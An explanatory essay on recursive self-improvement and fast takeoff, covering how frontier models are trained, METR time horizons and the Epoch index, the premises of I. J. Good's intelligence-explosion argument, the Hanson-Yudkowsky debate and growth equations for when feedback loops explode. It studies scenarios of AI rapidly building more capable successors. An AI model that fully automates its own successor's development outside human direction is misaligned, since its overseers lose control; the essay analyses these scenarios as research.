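# Recursive self-improvement, fast takeoff and the claim that knowledge does not grow on a mathematical schedule

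## What recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more with building the next ones. A fast takeoff is a transition, within months or less, from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good linked the two ideas when he argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People have disputed the argument ever since, partly because they use the same few terms to mean different things. Most of those terms make sense only to readers who know something about how a leading AI model is made.

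### How a leading model is made

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, sets an enormous quantity of numbers inside it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Later stages make the model useful. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Code and mathematics suit this method because a computer can check the answers (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

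*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). A researcher might propose a change to the model's internal design or a new way of filtering the training text. The team trains small models with and without the change and compares them. It then tests promising changes on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The changes that still help go into one large training run, which produces the model released to the public.

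The trials use far more computation than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computation for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Researchers call an amount of computation "compute", and the part used to test ideas "experimental compute". Because experiments use so much compute, laboratories value research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

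A laboratory can get a more able model in two ways. It can use more training compute, $T$, or it can find methods that get more out of the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute. Then $A$ has tripled, and a laboratory that spends as much as before gets the model that would earlier have cost three times as much. A tripling of $A$ and a tripling of $T$ come to the same thing, so ability $C$ depends on their product:

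$$C = f(A \times T)$$

The product $A \times T$ is "effective compute". Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. At threefold, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use in their own calculation, effective compute rises twelve- to fifteenfold a year. (The multiplication is only an approximation. Some methods pay off mainly in very large models, so $A$ is not really one number for all sizes.)

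The idea of an intelligence explosion in software depends on a difference between $T$ and $A$. Chips and electricity limit $T$, whereas $A$ is mostly a stock of ideas, which an AI researcher could in principle add to without anyone building another factory.

### Two yardsticks for ability

Claims that progress is speeding up require a measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of success on tasks from that set that take a skilled person twelve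 hours. This does not mean that the model works for twelve hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic also says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

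The estimates are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for such tasks are often guesses. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

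The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so systems can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmarks. The score has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope equivalent to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

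Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A higher score usually goes with a better model, but nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain as a point near the bottom. Time horizons have the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. These measures can therefore rank models fairly well, but they provide weaker support for a claim that the speed of progress has doubled.

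Both also lean towards well-specified tasks, which have a goal and an answer that is easy to check. In an open-ended problem, part of the work is figuring out the goal, the method or the test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which it takes from MIT Technology Review.

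### Several meanings of one phrase

In its loosest use, "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had this sense in mind when he said in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He is right, but as Cunningham and colleagues point out, this definition could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. For example, good steel can be used to make better tools for making steel.

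A more demanding use requires a feedback loop that accelerates, in which each gain makes the next come sooner. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a notation that helps here. They write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the thing under improvement in round $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on how well it works, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. An AI system can get better for many rounds while $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same. Improvement becomes recursive only when $\mathcal{I}$ itself improves. Even then progress need not speed up, because the next improvement may be harder to find, and the better improver may only just make up for it.

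In its strictest sense, recursive self-improvement means full automation of AI research, in which an AI builds its successor with no human contribution. Anthropic reserves the phrase for this, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A month before the company published that definition, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the phrase to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research at the same company. It was therefore correct to say both that recursive self-improvement had begun at Anthropic, in the looser sense, and that it might never happen, in the strict sense. It is less confusing to keep the phrase for AI that helps to build better AI, which then helps more, and to call the strict case "full automation".

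Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and define related terms instead. In their table of definitions, research is *automatable* when AI, working on its own, can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, out of habit or because regulators require it.

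*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A direct test would hold a laboratory's staff and chips fixed and check whether progress still gets faster as its models improve. No laboratory has run that experiment, and none is likely to. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so an observed acceleration could come from spending on staff and chips as well as from AI.

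An *intelligence explosion*, in the same table, occurs "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". For example, if ability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, again in the next three, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within two years. Nothing physical can follow such a curve to its end, so the term ordinarily means very rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI's own improvements. A writer who uses the mathematics of the strict definition to predict this kind of growth should explain where it would stop following the curve.

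None of these conditions guarantees the next. Even after AI has replaced every human researcher, progress could slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Conversely, acceleration might sustain itself while a fixed number of people are still involved in the research. Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency. AI may improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two.

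### How fast is fast?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from about human level to far above it. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many writers have since used "fast" for takeoffs of several months as well. The scale is hard to apply because today's models are far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others, so nobody can say exactly when a takeoff starts.

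In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for distinguishing slow from fast takeoff that needs no judgement about intelligence. It uses world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it. Even the slow takeoff would be rapid, because doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

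These tests can give different results. An AI might go from human level to far beyond it in a week, which is in the fastest category on Bostrom's scale, while factories, power stations and hospitals took years to adapt. World output would then grow gradually, and the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test.

Recent work mostly measures the speed of AI progress by how many years of progress at an earlier rate fit into a given period. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a possible acceleration in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range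 as roughly 1.3 to 3 years. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This measure can be used now, before AI reaches any defined endpoint or has a visible effect on world output. But it needs a scale of ability with equal units, and Lewis denies that anyone has one. It also measures the rate of progress, while a takeoff is defined by the amount of progress made. At a steady two times the earlier rate, ten years of progress would still take five years. Fitting it into six months would require twenty times the earlier rate.

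### Three cases

**A compiler that compiles itself.** A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate themselves. Suppose programmers add a technique for producing faster code. They run the old compiler on the new source and get a compiler that makes faster programs but is no faster itself. They run this new compiler on the same source and get one that is faster too. A third pass produces the same file again, and developers use the match as a check for mistakes. The technology contributes to its own improvement, so it fits the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, but no other. The programmers' builds finish slightly sooner, but the gain comes once, and in Liu and colleagues' terms the improver is still a group of programmers.

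**Computers that help to design chips.** Engineers lay out and test each generation of processors with software that runs on the previous one. This loop has continued for many generations, though it is not fully automatic, and the design tools improve along with the chips because faster machines can simulate larger designs. Whether the loop accelerates by itself depends on how strongly new discoveries respond to the existing stock of technology when research effort is held fixed. This response is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, and it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in semiconductors, as in agriculture. Steady progress in chips has needed ever more research effort, and it would have slowed if the research workforce had stayed the same size.

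**A coding agent that writes most of its own code.** An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adopts, including code for building later versions of Claude, which satisfies the loosest definition. It probably satisfies the accelerating one too, if METR's estimate is sound, since METR credits AI with most of the speed-up. It doesn't yet amount to full automation, because Anthropic writes that people still choose the goals and that Claude's judgement in choosing them lags well behind theirs. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the acceleration could sustain itself, based on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output. They found that the feedback was too weak, though growing stronger. The coding agent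 is therefore a case of recursive self-improvement in the working sense, but not yet an intelligence explosion under any definition.

Those who expect an intelligence explosion think the coding agent's loop will keep strengthening until AI can advance itself, and that decades of progress will then take months. Their critics reply that knowledge does not grow at the same rate as computation, because open-ended problems require creativity and contact with the world, which do not happen on a fixed schedule.

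## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The argument goes back to a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good had already predicted in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), that an explosion would "clearly" occur and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

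One step in the paragraph is sound, and the philosopher David Chalmers explains it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people have built the best machine they can design, and it designs machines better than they do. Then it can design a machine better than their best, and so better than itself. The next machine is in the same position, and so on. But this doesn't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to design. If each were 1% better than the last and took twice as long to design, the sequence would never end, but progress would keep slowing and there would be no explosion.

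To get from there to an explosion that changes the world, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI will do AI research as well as the best humans.
2. A gain in ability yields at least a proportionate gain in the rate of improvement.
3. No other input limits that rate.
4. The abilities that grow are the ones that solve the world's problems.

"Rate" here means proportional progress, such as doublings per year. If the second premise holds, each doubling of AI ability takes at most half as long as the one before.

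Good states only the first premise, and in a stronger form than he needs, because his machine beats people at everything. A machine that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same loop. This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it makes the argument rely more on the fourth premise. A machine that beats people at everything is by definition better at medical research too, but if it is only an excellent AI researcher, somebody has to show that its other abilities will grow as well. Good uses the word "unquestionably" in place of the second and third premises, which determine how fast everything happens.

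### Faster researchers on faster chips

Two mechanisms could drive the loop. Faster computers could run AI researchers faster, or AI researchers could find better AI designs that run on the same computers. Chalmers notes that either could happen without the other. The effect of faster computers is easier to calculate.

Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes 24 months of research at human pace. AI researchers take over the work, initially running at human speed. After 24 months they have computers that are twice as fast, and they move onto them. The next doubling takes another 24 months of work, but they now work twice as fast, so only 12 months pass on the calendar. The doublings after that take 6 months and 3 months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years:

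$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = 48 \text{ months}$$

After ten doublings the researchers run about a thousand times faster than people, and all the remaining doublings have to fit into the last day and a half of the 48 months. Each doubling still takes two years of the researchers' own working time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent theorist of AI risk, published this series in 1996. That November, he wrote on a mailing list that computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. Chalmers credits the argument to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but the artificial researchers in that paper become more numerous, not faster. Solomonoff assumed that a community of at most several thousand scientists and engineers halved the price of computing every four years. Money spent on AI adds artificial members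 to this community, a larger community brings prices down faster, and at lower prices the same money buys more members. Once the artificial researchers are as numerous as the human ones, the halving time drops from four years to two.

In Solomonoff's equations, the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time, whatever the budget. If the annual budget could initially buy the equivalent of the whole human community, this takes between four and five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. But Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid before that point, and he settled for growth of at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

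The 48-month series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took half as much work again as the one before, the doublings would take 24, 18, 13.5 months and so on, and the whole series would last 96 months. If each took twice as much work, the extra difficulty would exactly cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take 24 months forever. Yudkowsky once heard the futurist Ray Kurzweil suggest something like this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why difficulty should rise at just that rate. The question is fair, but it applies equally to the assumption that difficulty stays constant.

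The series also assumes that every step of the work runs at chip speed. Chip design may well do so if the designers are programs, but building a factory, etching the silicon and testing the first batch do not. Suppose that this physical work takes 6 of the original 24 months. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching 6 months but never falling below it. Progress would still become very fast by today's standards, but the first three doublings would take more than four years, and speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

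When the series appeared on the mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson immediately objected that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that it would double every two years of the researchers' own time (Hanson 1996). In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that hardware doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, although he had no figures and asked readers for some. This is a bigger problem for Solomonoff's growing community than for Yudkowsky's faster researchers, because a faster researcher can finish one step and start the next, while an extra researcher may have to wait. Sullivan (1998), another member of the list, wrote that chip designers already used computers to lay out and simulate their designs, so the historical doubling time of 24 months did not reflect the pace of unaided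 human minds. It already includes some of the speed-up that the series then adds.

The same day, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the series was an illustration and "not a technical argument", and that nothing justified assuming a constant doubling time forever. He still defended the series as a minimum because it left out any increase in intelligence. Hanson (1998) answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, in which case it was not a minimum. Hanson was right. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected chip speed to matter much. He thought that better algorithms would matter more, and that an AI would spread onto existing computers rather than wait years for the next generation of chips.

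### Better designs on the same computers

An AI that improves its own software raises algorithmic efficiency, not training compute, so it doesn't have to wait for a factory. Chess gives some idea of how far software can improve. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion. The newer program used about a fifth of the computation and was about 500 points stronger, enough to take roughly 95% of the points in a match. But human programmers found these improvements, and playing better chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs.

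So the design version depends heavily on the second premise, that more able AI improves at least proportionately faster. Chalmers tried to work out exactly what has to be true. He distinguishes human-level AI; "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", which exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that human-level AI is possible because brains appear to be machines that people could eventually emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. To get from AI to AI+, people need an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and the steady gains from more effective compute have so far supported that expectation.

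The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 generations. If it fails, the loop can stall even though every machine is better than the last. For example, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow.

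Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He notes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Talent clearly mattered a great deal then, but the example doesn't establish that each later generation will make an equally large step. Chalmers also concedes that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. This is a serious problem because, as Lewis argues, AI ability has no scale with equal units. It is less serious if "ability" just means how fast an AI does AI research, which a laboratory can try to measure.

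The proportionality thesis is also about how good a machine each generation can design, not how long the design takes. To get a fast explosion, Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than human brains. He classes resource limits, the subject of the third premise, as "defeaters", along with wars and decisions not to build more intelligent machines. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive *absent defeaters*. He argues that energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+, but he mostly sets the third premise aside.

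Chalmers gives more support for the fourth premise. To avoid relying on a single quantity called intelligence, he distinguishes a self-amplifying capacity $G$, such as programming ability, from a capacity $H$ that people care about. $G$ explodes if increases in it bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with more $G$. $H$ explodes along with it only if large enough increases in $G$ produce increases in $H$. An explosion in programming ability might therefore bring no explosion in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make an explosion interesting, but he calls this an open question and finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

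Yudkowsky's 2013 paper addresses the second and third premises together, using a nuclear reactor as a simple model. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same $k$ but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a reaction thus depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

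For AI, $k$ represents how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and the delays come from things like chip factories and slow experiments. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle** ($k$ below 1). Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement quickly peters out.
- **Combustion** ($k$ slightly above 1). AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system matters much.
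- **Explosion** ($k$ far above 1, with short delays). An AI improves itself far beyond human level before it needs any new factory.

One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He admits that this is hard to quantify. Natural selection rather than early humans improved those brains, and it did not get any cleverer as brains improved. The fossil record may therefore be evidence of how quickly improvements get harder to find, but it can't show that a cleverer designer finds the next one sooner, as the second premise requires.

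Yudkowsky is more cautious about experiments. He writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thought limits them rather than equipment. He concludes that an AI would probably spend some time waiting for the physical world, but not very much by human standards. Whether equipment sits idle at night is a good test, but by that test AI research looks more like astronomy, because AI laboratories use most of their research computation for experiments and keep their chips running when the staff go home.

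### What Hanson disputed

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's position that AI would probably go through a "fast, local increase in capability", which the two called "foom". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Hanson mainly disputed that the increase would be local. In the scenario he doubts, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find a single big innovation in software architecture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues instead that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with a few bigger ones now and then. If so, one project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

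It also matters whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky noted that poorer countries can catch up with richer ones because they can easily import knowledge, whereas chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because human genes did not spread to them. He expected AI projects to be more like the second case, but admitted that the success of open-source chess programs, which share their improvements, had moved him towards Hanson's view.

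Hanson accepted that growth could become extremely fast. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and estimated that after the next one, the world economy would double every week to month. He preferred this "outside view", which extrapolates from similar past cases, because he thought people make too many mistakes when they reason about the details of something new. Yudkowsky objected that all the growth since the invention of farming came from people whose brains stayed essentially the same, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

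Both had a point. A trend may well break when its cause changes, but Yudkowsky's alternative relied on quantities such as $k$, which nobody had measured for AI. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation from uplift is an early attempt at the kind of causal model he wanted, and it finds the feedback too weak to sustain itself.

Yudkowsky's accounts of Hanson's views are not always reliable. He took Hanson's model of an economy of emulated human brains to imply that better-designed minds would add little, and Hanson replied that a model can omit an important factor without implying that the factor is small. In *Foom Debate, Again*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson rejected another of Yudkowsky's summaries of his position. None of the four premises requires a single project to win, so someone could accept them all and still agree with Hanson that the explosion would happen across many companies and countries.

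### Which premise each group of critics denies

Some critics deny the first premise, that AI will do AI research as well as the best humans, because they doubt that AI can have original ideas or good research taste. Chalmers discusses an older form of this objection from Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle objected that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything, but this does not affect the premise, which concerns only what the machine can do. If the premise is false, AI can still speed up research, but only until the work left to humans limits the speed.

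Critics who think that ideas get harder to find deny the second premise, that gains in ability bring proportionate gains in the rate of improvement. In a 1996 message that Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson raised the possibility that getting smarter might become difficult so quickly that smarter beings take longer to do it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

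The third premise is that no other input limits the rate of improvement. People who point to shortages of chips or data, or to the months a training run takes, deny this. They can still accept that AI will become a brilliant researcher, because a brilliant researcher also has to wait for results. The fourth premise is that the abilities that grow are the ones that solve the world's problems. People who think curing diseases or building power stations depends mostly on trials, permits and construction deny this premise. They can accept an intelligence explosion and still expect the world outside the computer to change slowly.

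The claim that knowledge does not grow on a mathematical schedule can be an objection to any of the four premises. It is an objection to the first if it means that machines lack creativity, and to the second if it means that discoveries get harder. If it means that knowledge requires contact with the world, it could be an objection to the third, because AI researchers need experiments, or to the fourth, because researchers in other fields need them too.

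## Which growth laws produce an explosion and which do not

A loop in which better AI helps to build better AI can fade out, grow steadily or explode. What happens depends on how strongly the rate of improvement responds to the level already reached. The simplest way to study this is with one equation. Let $A$ be the level of the technology, for example algorithmic efficiency, and let $\dot{A}$ be the amount by which $A$ grows per unit of time. Then

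$$\dot{A} = A^p$$

For any $p$ above 0, a higher level brings faster improvement, so every such case involves feedback. Only some of them explode.

### Three exponents

Suppose $A$ starts at 1. The solutions for three values of $p$ are:

- $p = 0.5$: $A = (1 + t/2)^2$
- $p = 1$: $A = e^t$
- $p = 1.5$: $A = 1/(1 - t/2)^2$

| Time | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
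| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

At time 1 the three levels are still fairly close. At time 1.9 the level for $p = 1.5$ is 60 times higher than the next highest, and at time 2 it is infinite because its formula divides by zero.

The dividing line is 1 because successive doublings of $A$ take less and less time only when $p$ is greater than 1. Each doubling needs twice as large an increase as the last (going from 2 to 4 is an increase of 2, going from 4 to 8 is an increase of 4), but improvement is also $2^p$ times as fast. If $p$ is 1, the speed doubles too, so every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units. If $p$ is 0.5, the speed rises only 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If $p$ is 1.5, the speed rises 2.83-fold, so the doublings take 0.59, 0.41,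 0.29 units and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 2 units of time.

The 48-month series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, corresponds to $p = 2$. The second premise of the explosion argument, that a gain in ability yields at least a proportionate gain in the rate of improvement, also corresponds to $p = 2$. That premise is stronger than necessary, because any $p$ above 1 leads to infinity at time $1/(p-1)$.

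Growth with an exponent just above 1 can take a long time to explode. With an exponent of 1.01, the level becomes infinite only at time 100. At time 1.9, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 give levels of 6.6, 6.7 and 6.8. Although the mathematical threshold is sharp, growth just above it is at first hard to distinguish from growth just below it.

### Felten's logarithm

Feedback can also be much weaker than in any of these cases. The computer scientist Ed Felten described an example in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten started from chess. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like this, so that exponential improvements in a machine's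 intelligence produced only linear improvements in its performance as a designer. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

$$\dot{A} = \log A$$

In this case $A$ grows roughly like $T \log T$, where $T$ is the time elapsed, which is barely faster than a straight line. $A$ has to start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and $A$ would never grow. If it starts at 2, it reaches about 500 at time 100 and about 7,800 at time 1,000, so it grows about 16-fold when the time increases tenfold. Every machine still designs a better one, and does so faster than its predecessor could, but there is no explosion.

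The equation is a sound counterexample to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the chess evidence for it is weaker. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, which is odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. So chess programs improved linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is unclear which description is better, and the straight line may come from the choice of scale. An explosion depends on how much sooner a better designer finds the next improvement, and chess ratings are not evidence about that.

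Ord shows that the lack of an agreed scale for AI ability matters less for growth to infinity than for other kinds of growth. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove an infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The exception is a scale with a maximum. Suppose an AI makes mistakes less and less often until, on some date, it stops making any. The average time between its mistakes goes to infinity on that date, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's set, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples.

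### Adding up the loops

AI research has more than one kind of feedback, so a single exponent has to represent several effects. Cunningham and colleagues work out how to combine them. In the core loop of their basic model, higher algorithmic efficiency, $A$, increases the ability of AI models, $C$, because better methods make better models. Higher ability then increases the rate of algorithmic improvement, $\dot{A}$, because better models help with research. These improvements accumulate in $A$, which closes the loop.

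There is also a shorter loop, with an arrow straight from $A$ to $\dot{A}$, because the methods researchers have already found make the next one easier or harder to find, regardless of how capable the AI is. Human labour and training compute are external inputs, which the model holds constant.

Each arrow has a strength, which is an elasticity. The calculation has three steps, illustrated here with invented numbers:

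1. **Multiply along each loop.** Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises ability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in ability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% through the core loop.
2. **Add the loops.** Suppose the direct arrow contributes another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%.
3. **Compare the total with one.** Here it is less than 1, so proportional growth slows down as $A$ rises. If better AI became more useful in research, and the 0.8 on the second arrow rose to 1.4, the core loop would contribute 0.7 and the total would be 1.1. Progress would then speed up with no extra people or chips.

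In symbols, acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$. The total plays the same role as $p$, because the elasticity of $A^p$ with respect to $A$ is simply $p$. Neither loop has to exceed 1 by itself. When Cunningham and colleagues found today's feedback too weak, this meant a total below 1.

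A total above 1 may not last, because elasticities can change. Suppose training a model consists of two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. The AI may get better at its half faster and faster, but overall efficiency cannot more than double until the other half improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

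The economy adds another loop, in which better AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips produce better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for many linked fields of research together with this economic loop. Growth explodes if the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

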